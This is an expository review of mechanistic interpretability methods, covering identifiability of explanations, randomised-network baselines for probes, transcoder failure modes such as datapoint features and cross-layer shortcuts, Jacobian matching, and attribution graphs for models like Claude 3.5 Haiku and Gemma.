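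- The admissible explanations, E, are the candidates. They might be all the circuits in a network, or all transcoders of a certain width.
- The error measure, D, gives the distance between the network's answer to a query and the explanation's answer.

The score of an explanation e is its average error over the queries:

L(e) = average over q in μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one member of E has the lowest score, up to any relabelling the researchers accept. Interchange-intervention accuracy equals 1 − L when the queries are equally weighted swaps and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

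| Case | Queries | Admissible explanations | Number with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sussmann's theorem | The output for every real input | Minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer | One, up to order and signs |
| Circuits for XOR | Outputs on noisy versions of four inputs, plus activations to fit the readings | All circuits, with any logic gates that fit | 45,543 |
| Mappings for XOR | Outputs after swaps | Two formulas, placed in any neurons | 159 |

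Sussmann's theorem gives a unique answer because it assumes infinitely many queries and a narrow class of candidates. Méloux and colleagues used far fewer queries and allowed far more candidates.

### Why more queries help

*The Dead Salmons* uses a tiny system to show how queries eliminate candidates. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1, so the output always equals X. There are four possible circuits: A alone, B alone, both, or neither. Each circuit makes its predictions with every node outside it set to 0.

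If the queries cover only ordinary outputs, three of the four circuits have no error, because either node is sufficient by itself. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the real system outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes.

When at least one candidate answers every query correctly, the survivors are the candidates that make no mistakes. A new query can reveal a mistake but can't undo one, so adding queries either shrinks the set of survivors or leaves it unchanged. Removing candidates from E can also shrink the set, but this is riskier because it can exclude the right explanation before anyone tests it, whereas a new query never eliminates an explanation that is right about everything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore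 asks researchers to report such restrictions as assumptions. Enlarging E can add survivors, and if researchers admit any reversible alignment map, as in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, every algorithm with the right outputs survives.

A narrow E can also give a unique answer that is wrong. If the only candidates are straight lines, one of them will usually fit a network best, even if the network computes a curve. The lowest error among the candidates shows whether E contains a good explanation. If that error is high, the best candidate is a poor explanation even if it is unique.

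The queries to add depend on which surrogates they need to tell apart. Suppose one surrogate of a loan network divides debt by income and refuses applicants above 0.4, while another subtracts 0.4 times income from debt and refuses applicants if the result is positive. The two always give the same decision. Swapping the intermediate value between two applicants doesn't tell the surrogates apart either, because that value alone determines the decision in both. A better query is to double an applicant's debt and income and check whether the corresponding activation in the network changes. For example, a debt of 5,000 and an income of 10,000 give a ratio of 0.5 and a difference of 1,000. Doubling both amounts leaves the ratio unchanged but raises the difference to 2,000.

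Researchers have to think of both surrogates before they can choose that query. In large networks, one component may take over from another only in certain contexts, and researchers may not know which intervention would reveal this. *The Dead Salmons* treats finding such interventions as an open problem.

Transcoders are usually trained on a weak set of queries, which cover only the MLP layer's outputs on ordinary text. Training runs with different random starting weights produce partly different features, which suggests that these queries do not determine a single transcoder, even with the sparsity penalty.

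### Tests on randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

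The equivalent test for an interpretability method is to apply it to a network with the same design and random weights. Researchers repeat this with B random networks and compare their scores with the score for the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks scores as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. A small p means the method rarely produces such a good score for a network that has learned nothing.

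*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three tests of this kind on probes, which are simple classifiers or equations that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. The first test used activations from the language model BERT to predict whether a film review was positive. At every layer, the probe did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes trained on the same layer of 100 randomised copies of BERT. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words appear in positive reviews without using anything the network has learned.

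A second test used probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies.

In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160m. This time the randomised copies kept the original word vectors and had random weights in the layers after them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers improved the predictions slightly, and by the end of the network their advantage over the random layers was statistically clear. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

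Researchers can apply the same test to surrogates. Using sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders, they have found seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights. If a transcoder's features were just as readable in a randomised copy of the target network, their readability would be poor evidence about what the target had learned. A close match to the outputs of a random MLP layer would still show that the transcoder imitates that layer well, even though the layer does nothing useful.

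Randomisation can expose an explanation that would have appeared anyway, but it does not distinguish between two explanations that both pass. In an additional experiment, Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Finding an explanation was correct, since the networks did compute the gate, but the search could not single one out.

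### Realism about algorithms

Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm whether or not researchers can tell which one it is. In their view, 45,543 explanations survived because the tests were too weak. The two-node example supports this view, since adding one kind of intervention was enough to find the right circuit.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter tests could help. The circuit-first search tested only whether a circuit could produce the behavior by itself, not whether the rest of the network contributed. They recommend that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states, and that researchers show that any component they leave out makes no difference. But they doubt that any test will always produce a unique answer. Physicists, for example, can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which posit different underlying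 quantities but make identical predictions.

*The Dead Salmons* argues that identifiability matters even more to realists than to other researchers, because a realist who wants to discover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. The paper doesn't ask realists to give up their view.

A realist could reply that the weights are the one true description and the candidates are all summaries of them. This removes some of the conflict, because two summaries that leave out different things can both be accurate, as with the neuron that may carry a count.

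### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several theories that fit the data. In the framework, this preference either removes complicated candidates from E or counts against them. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind for explanations of neural networks. Sussmann's theorem is a good precedent for the approach, as it gives a unique answer only because it is restricted to minimal networks.

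Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the candidates to a single explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra node is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation. In the two-node system, the explanations "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple, and swapping A and B leaves the system unchanged, so no preference that treats the two nodes alike can favor one explanation over the other.

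Using simplicity to break the tie would select the wrong circuit. Someone who looked only at ordinary outputs and preferred the smallest circuit would reject the circuit with both nodes, the only one that predicts the interventions correctly. A similar error is possible with a network that uses two units to compute 5tanh(3x) − 3tanh(3x), because the simplest network with the same outputs needs only one unit, computing 2tanh(3x). Trained networks often contain redundant parts, so an explanation can be simpler than the network's actual mechanism. Simplicity is a safer guide after researchers have tried the interventions that might reveal such parts.

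### Doing without uniqueness

Pragmatists can accept that several explanations fit the evidence. If all of them correctly answer the questions someone cares about, that person can use whichever is most convenient. Méloux and colleagues see this reasoning in the dispute over dormant pathways, where defenders of distributed alignment search argued in part that its explanations still let people predict and control a network.

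The surviving explanations agree on the queries that researchers asked, but they may disagree on others. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the two-node system from responding to X. She accepts the explanation that A carries the signal, based on ordinary outputs, so she deletes A. The system still responds because B is sufficient. The explanation was adequate for predicting outputs but wrong about the effect of a deletion. A pragmatist would say her purpose required queries about deletions from the start.

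*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to pragmatism, but recommends that researchers report every surviving explanation instead of picking one. Here they would report that either node may be enough, and the engineer would know to test both before relying on the deletion.

The surviving candidates can also support a definite claim if it holds in all of them. In the XOR network with four successful formulas, Méloux and colleagues found 12 perfect mappings. The mappings differ in which neurons hold "A or B", but in all of them the second neuron of the first layer separates the case where both inputs are true from the other cases. Within that search, the evidence identified that neuron's role but did not narrow the candidates to one mechanism.

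## Surrogates of small networks whose mechanism is known

If several mechanisms fit the evidence about a network, researchers can't check whether a surrogate has the right one. They can avoid this problem by setting a small network's weights by hand, so that they know its mechanism before training a surrogate on it. In two experiments of this kind, a transcoder could have copied the network's mechanism exactly, but the sparsity penalty led it to a different one.

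### One repeated input

Olah used a single layer that returns the absolute value of each of its inputs. For each input xᵢ, it adds the outputs of two ReLU units:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

One unit responds to positive values and the other to negative values, and no unit receives more than one input. To make training data, Olah gave each input a random value between −1 and 1 with a fixed probability, and set it to zero otherwise. Transcoders trained on these data learned almost exactly the network's units.

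He then created a special input vector, p, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 everywhere else, and repeated it throughout the training data. The network handles p like any other input. Some transcoders nevertheless learned a feature specifically for p, which Olah calls a datapoint feature. It adds this to the output:

p × ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three inputs, and training sets the numbers λ and b. Suppose there are only three inputs, so p = (1, 1, 1), with λ = 1 and b = 2.

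| Input | Network's output | Datapoint feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

At p, the feature produces the right answer by itself. At (1, 1, 0) it is inactive, so other features must produce the output. Near p it produces an error that the network doesn't, because lowering one input lowers all three outputs.

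Training favors this feature because of the sparsity penalty. A transcoder that copied the network would need three active features at p, and the datapoint feature replaces them with one. This reduces the total penalty every time p appears in the data, and the reduction is larger when the penalty is stronger. Olah varied how often p was repeated and how strong the penalty was, and found that the product of the two determined whether datapoint features formed.

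To measure memorization, he compared a feature's output at p with what a feature for a single input could produce:

m = ReLU(y·p̂ − max(y₁, y₂, y₃))

Here y is the feature's output at p, and p̂ is p scaled to length 1. The feature in the table outputs (1, 1, 1), so y·p̂ is about 1.73 and m is 0.73. A feature that outputs (1, 0, 0) has a y·p̂ of 0.58, so its m is 0.

When p made up 5% of the data, barely enough for memorization, the transcoder learned one datapoint feature. It also kept a feature for each of the three inputs that make up p, but with input weights rotated so that the feature no longer responded to p. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃) is 1 at (1, 0, 0) and 0 at p. This feature gives 0.5 instead of 1 at (1, 1, 0), but that hardly raises the average error if few training inputs have several nonzero entries.

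Large models probably memorize some of their training data, and in those cases a datapoint feature would be accurate. But someone who reads only the transcoder can't tell whether the model or the transcoder memorized an input.

### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the matrix that records how sensitive each output is to each input. At p, each of the network's outputs depends only on the corresponding input, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The datapoint feature makes every output depend equally on every input, so its Jacobian is all ones.

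Comparing Jacobians has an advantage over comparing weights because two layers can have different weights and still compute the same function. In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum over the active units, and each unit contributes its output weights multiplied by its input weights. Reordering or rescaling the units leaves this sum unchanged.

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. In the example, six of the nine entries differ by 1, so the squared difference is 6. A layer of a language model has millions of entries, and calculating them all for every training input would be extremely expensive. Olah therefore estimated the difference with random vectors v:

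‖J_MLP − J_TC‖² = K × average of ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

J_MLP and J_TC are the Jacobians of the original layer and the transcoder. Multiplying a Jacobian by v gives the change in the output when the input moves slightly in the direction of v. A computer can calculate this product without the full matrix. The constant K depends on how v is drawn, and is 1 if each entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the example, v = (1, 1, 1) gives 12 and v = (1, 1, −1) gives 4. Of the eight possible vectors, two give 12 and six give 4, so the average is 6, as it should be.

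Adding this term removed the datapoint feature, though the features for the three inputs in p stayed slightly rotated.

A transcoder can also match the Jacobian without learning the right features. For example, at x = 1, ReLU(100x − 99.9) has an activation of only 0.1 but a slope of 100. With an output weight of 0.01, it adds 0.001 to the output and 1 to the Jacobian. An ordinary sparsity penalty adds up activations, so it penalizes this feature very little. Olah found that a penalty closer to a count of active features helped significantly. He also suggested penalizing each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the size of its input weights times the size of its output weights. That product is 100 × 0.01 = 1 here, the same as for ReLU(x) with an output weight of 1, so the steep feature would no longer get a smaller penalty.

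A perfect match to the network's Jacobian may not be desirable. Many researchers think networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction, which belongs to the feature, and nine weak ones, which are side effects of the shared neurons. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would have to copy the side effects too. Olah gives no threshold for a good enough match, and he presents all these results as preliminary.

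Jacobian matching is still a test of outputs, since two systems that compute the same function have the same Jacobian. It is stricter than the usual test because it covers each training example and the inputs close to it. It can expose a datapoint feature, but it could not distinguish two multi-step programs that always give the same answer.

An earlier study of whole networks also found that Jacobian matching helps but does not fully solve the problem. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues trained students on images with planted cues. Each image joined a photograph to a picture of clothing, and some also had a box of random pixels whose position gave away the answer. When both the teacher's and the student's data included the box, students trained only to match outputs relied on it and ignored the photograph and the clothing, although the teachers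 also favored the box. With Jacobian matching, students did better on some cues that only the teacher had seen and worse on some that only the student had seen, as an imitation should, but the transfer was imperfect. The study defines a mechanism as the set of cues a model relies on, so it does not test whether the student processes those cues in the same steps as the teacher.

### Two steps turned into one

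In Olah's experiment, the transcoder got the details of a single layer wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a transcoder that left out a whole layer's computation. Georg Lange and his collaborators set a network's weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

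f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input (1, −1, −1, 1), both XORs are true. The units e and h are 1, f and g are 0, and i is 1. If c and d were equal, g and h would both be 0, the sum would be 1, and i would be 0.

The team trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, as well as per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer. Each had 32 features per layer, and both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. The per-layer transcoders kept the two steps, since their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and became active only when the whole expression was true.

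With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features worked together as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four each detected a case in which one XOR was false and canceled the corresponding intermediate results.

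If a researcher cuts the connection between the layers, i is 0 for every input, which shows that the network does not get its answer directly from the inputs. Someone who read this transcoder would conclude that it does.

### Why the penalty favors the shortcut

The shortcut needs fewer active features than the two-step solution, because a cross-layer feature that is already active can write to later layers with little or no increase in the sparsity penalty.

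Some penalties also depend on the size of a feature's output weights, but they are still lower for the shortcut. The usual version joins the feature's output weights for all layers into one long vector and uses its length. If a feature writes to N layers with weights of length 1 for each, the joint vector has length √N, while N separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of N. With nine layers, the length is 3 for the single feature and 9 for the separate features.

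*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same joint length to choose which features stay active in a language model's transcoder. It too reports more active features in the first layers than the difficulty of reconstructing those layers would suggest.

Lange's team proposed several changes but had not tested them. They thought the most promising was to measure the length for each layer separately and add the results, so that the penalty for writing to nine layers would be 9. This removes the reduced penalty for writing to several layers, but it does not reward a transcoder for including the intermediate step. A reader who had tried it on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were spread across the layers. The reader also reported that the sizes of the output weights varied more, which made the penalty harder to tune.

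Another proposal is to let each feature write only to nearby layers, such as the next five. In an 80-layer model, this limit would also reduce the number of output weight matrices from more than 3,000 to fewer than 500. It would not have prevented the shortcut in the Boolean network, because that network's two layers are next to each other.

The team also considered penalizing large differences between layers in the number of active features, though this could make a transcoder learn spurious features for a layer that does very little. Finally, they suggested rewarding features whose activations follow those of the network's neurons. This would use evidence from inside each layer, which the usual training objective leaves out, but it would work poorly where a neuron responds to several unrelated things.

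Shabalin and Piotrowski found some indirect support for the concern in two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This does not show that the features are wrong, because a feature that correctly combined several neurons would also not closely resemble any one of them.

### Whether faithfulness is more than good prediction

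In an online discussion of the Boolean experiment, one reader asked for inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder and the network give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The reader cared about a wrong circuit only if it led to wrong predictions about inputs unlike those already tested.

Lange thought the test was a good idea but did not accept it as a definition of faithfulness, because two systems can agree on every input, including unfamiliar ones, and still have different mechanisms. For example, one system can multiply any pair of numbers correctly by repeated addition, and another by the method taught in school.

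The reader's test would detect at least one version of the shortcut. That version uses four features of the form ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), one for each input that makes the expression true, and their sum equals i for all 16 inputs. But for (1.5, −1.5, 1, 1), the network computes e = 2 and i = 1, while all four features are 0.

Another reader pointed out that a single wide layer can compute anything, so a one-layer surrogate might give the right output for every input, and asked whether the missing step would still matter. Lange replied that no one-layer surrogate of this network could be faithful, because the network takes two steps. In his view, people use a cross-layer transcoder to learn how a model solved a task, and they cannot learn that from perfect reconstruction.

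A single layer of ReLU features cannot exactly match this network on all real inputs, because the boundary at which i becomes positive bends, while units that take the inputs directly have flat boundaries. But a wide enough layer could approximate the network as closely as desired over a limited range of inputs, so the second reader's question still needs an answer.

The missing step matters to anyone who plans to edit the network, because they need to know that i depends on e, f, g and h. Changing an intermediate result affects repeated addition and the school method differently, so much of the disagreement disappears if predictions about such edits count too.

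A network's mechanism matters even to someone who cares only about its outputs. Nobody can test every unfamiliar input, and a correct account of how the network works is one of the few grounds for trusting a prediction about an untested one. Olah worries about unfaithful transcoders partly because a different mechanism may generalize differently. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly say that when a surrogate's form differs from the network's, it is hard to predict how the network will behave on a different kind of data.

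### Planting a mechanism in a trained network

The Boolean network's lookup table is short because the network is so small. A similar table for an AND of twenty XORs would need more than a million features for the true cases alone, so training might not produce one. Larger networks with known mechanisms would be a better test.

Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights, can produce networks whose mechanism is known. But they are very different from trained networks, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains new transformers to follow the compiled programs. Its method builds on interchange intervention training, which swaps internal values between runs and adjusts the network until its outputs match the program's.

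That method can leave unwanted computation in the rest of the network. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and its output is the sum of three parts:

A = 3x + 2

B = x

C = −x

Only A has a counterpart in the program. The network's output is always correct because B and C cancel. Swapping A between two runs always has the predicted effect, but swapping B alone changes the output, which should not happen according to the program.

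Gupta and colleagues added a second kind of swap to the training. It replaces values in parts of the network outside the planned circuit, and the training penalizes any resulting change in the output. Without this swap, those parts often affected the output. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs. The full collection has 86 models. 85 follow compiled programs, and one follows a simplified circuit for naming the person who receives something.

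The planted circuits made it possible to rank methods that search for circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and observes the effect, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts it can mask. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits worked out by hand, had not shown either method to be better. But Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, and these were unusually small in the new models, possibly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained them, so the ranking might differ in ordinary networks. Small gradients would also make these models a questionable test of Jacobian matching.

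The collection has other limits as a test of surrogates. Each model performs only one task and has few features, so Gupta and colleagues did not use it to test sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a vector of activations from itself through a sparse layer. The circuits also specify only what whole attention heads and MLP layers do, not the steps inside an MLP layer, where a transcoder is most likely to go wrong. When Gupta and colleagues set parts outside the circuits to zero instead of swapping their values, the outputs sometimes changed. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, though many researchers consider setting values to zero an unreliable test.

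### A close fit to known units

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model that has the form of a transcoder, using simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute to the output at a time. A transcoder trained on this model should therefore recover the model's own neurons.

They trained a transcoder on the middle layer and gave it as many features as the layer has neurons and the same limit of eight, so a perfect copy was possible. Its normalized error was only 0.01. For each neuron, they found the transcoder feature with the most similar output weights. The average cosine similarity was 0.709, where 1 would be a perfect match and random vectors would score about 0.24. A sparse autoencoder did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465, even though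 it received the layer's output as its input.

A transcoder can reproduce 99% of a layer's output while many of its features only roughly match the neurons. This may be partly because the similarity score counts every neuron equally, while a rarely active neuron has little effect on the error, so training does little to make a feature match it.

An experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski supports this explanation. They trained students to imitate one MLP layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B. A student with the same design and number of neurons (10,240) left 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in it. The strength of a neuron's activations was the best predictor they found of whether the neuron had a match. A student with an eighth as many neurons left 15.2% of the variance unexplained and closely matched only 0.9% of the original neurons.

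An original neuron that responds to an opening parenthesis in an aside had no match in a student with a quarter of the original width. The student had a neuron for parentheses before citations, but it pushed the output in the wrong direction. Most of the correct effect came from student neurons that respond to dashes, commas and digits. The student therefore approximated the original neuron's contribution by combining parts that the original layer does not use for that purpose.

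## Surrogates of real language models

Researchers can check a surrogate of a hand-built network against the mechanism they gave the network. Nobody knows the full mechanism of a trained language model, so researchers have to rely on evidence that is less direct. They can change something inside both the language model and its surrogate and compare the effects, or train several surrogates of the same model and see whether they agree. They can also look for the surrogate's parts in the language model.

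### Tracing a single prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method that many later studies build on. Working at Anthropic, they trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The transcoder's imitation of the MLP layer ℓ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier ones write to it:

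ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k up to ℓ

Here a(k) lists the feature activations at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) is the matrix of weights those features use to write to layer ℓ. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

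Without corrections, as Barez and colleagues noted, the replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with it on only about half of the test prompts. But the test was demanding, because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The 98.7% agreement that Mao and colleagues report came from a different model and from prompts for their own tasks, so the two figures are not comparable. Errors also build up in a replacement model, because each transcoder after the first receives activations that the earlier ones have distorted, and it was not trained on such activations.

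To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use the corrected replacement model with its fixed attention patterns, and also fix the factors that the model uses to rescale its activations. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, which they draw as an attribution graph. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error terms) and the possible outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight:

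A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of s on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection from s to t. If the activation is 2 and the connection strength is 0.5, s adds 1 to the input of t. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show what produces them. The full graph is too large to read, but removing about nine-tenths of the nodes typically reduces what it accounts for by only a fifth.

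For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph contains several parallel paths. One computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, others estimate the size of the total, and together they give 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the activations of the features for a number ending in 6. Haiku then answered 98, so only the last digit changed. They note that 9 + 9 ends in 8, as if the model had used the 9 twice. But when they suppressed the 9 instead, Haiku answered 91, whereas using the 6 twice would have given 92. The graph correctly indicated which part of the answer would change, but this reading of it did not reliably give the new digit.

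### How well the predicted effects held up

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that in such experiments, researchers change the transcoder's features but measure the effect on the original model's output. In its example, the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If researchers suppress the feature for Texas and activate one for California, the model answers "Sacramento". This result is evidence about the original model that comparing ordinary outputs could not provide.

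Some of the apparent confirmation is automatic, though. Suppose that in a graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a certain word more likely. Direct effects, such as A's effect on B, follow almost entirely from the transcoder's weights, so suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, however the original model works. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they get this result "for free". The informative test is whether C and the word's probability also change as predicted.

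They took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off each feature in turn, and compared the resulting changes in later features with the influence that the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which. But the comparison ignored whether each effect was positive or negative, and it seems to have included direct effects, which probably raised the correlation.

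In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement model, then compared the resulting shifts in activations. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew in later layers, especially in the size of the shifts. The largest transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs best but did slightly worse on this test than smaller ones, so improving the fit to the outputs evidently did not make the replacement model respond more like the original.

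The experiments on individual prompts were more successful, but they were also easier to pass. They usually changed groups of features at once, at whichever layers gave the largest effect, and often by much more than switching the features off would. Success under these conditions shows that the features can push the output in the predicted direction, but it gives little support to the exact strengths in the graph.

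Some graphs also leave out the main step. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features that respond to text after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depends on attention patterns, which the method takes as given. In the graph for a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms. The corrected replacement model matches the original's output exactly in both cases, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal what the graphs leave out.

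### Two accounts of a software license

Another check is to train two kinds of surrogate on the same model and compare them. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a path of seven successive features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer. It is partly designed to do this, because language models often amplify the same information over many layers, and a single feature makes the graph easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph left out. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph describes the model incorrectly.

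Georg Lange's team found that a cross-layer transcoder could turn a two-step Boolean calculation into one step, then looked for signs that this is a general problem. They trained both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and similar settings. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

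They also compared public transcoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, adding up how much the features in each layer contributed to the most likely next token. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew steadily from layer to layer, while with the cross-layer transcoder nearly all of it came from the first two layers. Different groups had trained these transcoders, so the cross-layer design may not be the only reason for the difference. The pattern fits the shortcut that Lange's team suspected, but early features would also dominate if the transcoder had correctly merged information that the model merely repeats.

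Their most detailed example is the MIT License, a standard text that lets people reuse software. Gemma has memorized it and correctly predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph attributes this to two groups of late features. One makes forms of "sell" more likely, and the other makes present-tense verbs more likely after a list of such verbs. On this account, Gemma uses general knowledge of grammar and adds a small memorized correction. In the cross-layer graph, the features for "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers that respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere, which suggests that Gemma simply looks up the memorized phrase.

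Lange's team found no counterpart in the cross-layer graph to the verb features, so they tested whether those features were real. When they pushed the features in the opposite direction, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". In a license the team had invented, the same change made forms such as "publishing" and "printing" more likely. The features also became active where expected in 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 prompts without such lists.

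Gemma therefore probably has a general representation of verb form that the cross-layer transcoder missed. But a feature can change the output when researchers intervene on it and still play little part when the model recites a license. Lange's team accept that Gemma may use a lookup, in which case the extra structure came from the per-layer transcoders and not from Gemma. To find out which account is right, they suggest cutting the connection between two layers for the feature in question. If the later layer only copies the earlier layer's output, the behavior should persist after the cut. If the later layer depends on an intermediate result, the behavior should fail. This test was easy in the Boolean network, where each quantity had its own place, but it would be much harder in Gemma.

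### Features that copy neurons

Per-layer transcoders have problems of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public ones, for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and looked for each feature's closest match among the neurons of the original layer. In these models, a neuron multiplies two numbers:

a = σ(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the incoming vector, g and u are the neuron's two lists of incoming weights, and σ is a nonlinear function. The neuron responds mainly to inputs in the direction u + g when its activation is large and positive, and to inputs in the direction u − g when it is large and negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its incoming and outgoing weights both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one unit.

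Neuron features were rare in early layers but common in later ones. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they made up from 5.9% of all features in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. They were active much more often than other features, so they accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activations. A researcher reading a late part of an attribution graph is therefore often looking at the model's own neurons.

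To see which features respond as the original layer does, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder, using a cosine similarity:

alignment = ⟨J_MLP, J_TC⟩ / (‖J_MLP‖ × ‖J_TC‖)

The top line multiplies the corresponding entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. An alignment of 1 means the matrices are the same apart from overall scale. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's alignment with the MLP layer was only about 0.3. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features, so Shabalin and Piotrowski could also calculate the alignment for groups of features. The alignment was about 0.3 for the neuron features alone and about 0.05 for all the other features together.

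This transcoder thus responds to small changes in its input quite differently from the layer it imitates, and nearly all the agreement comes from features that copy neurons. The low score for the other features counts against them but doesn't prove them wrong, because even a good transcoder might not match the layer's Jacobian exactly, as Olah argued.

### Training the transcoder again

A feature that reflects something in the model should reappear if researchers retrain the transcoder from different random weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this with transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that had a close match in the other run.

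| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Recurring features that copy neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

Most of the recurring features were copies of neurons, except in the largest transcoder, where slightly under half were. Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of recurring features. In the largest transcoder, about 98% of features had no close match in the other run.

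In transcoders trained by the same method, many features that didn't copy neurons had barely changed during training. Their incoming weights had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random initial values, while the weights of features that copied neurons had almost no similarity to theirs. With another training method, most of the features that were ever active had changed substantially, whether or not they copied neurons.

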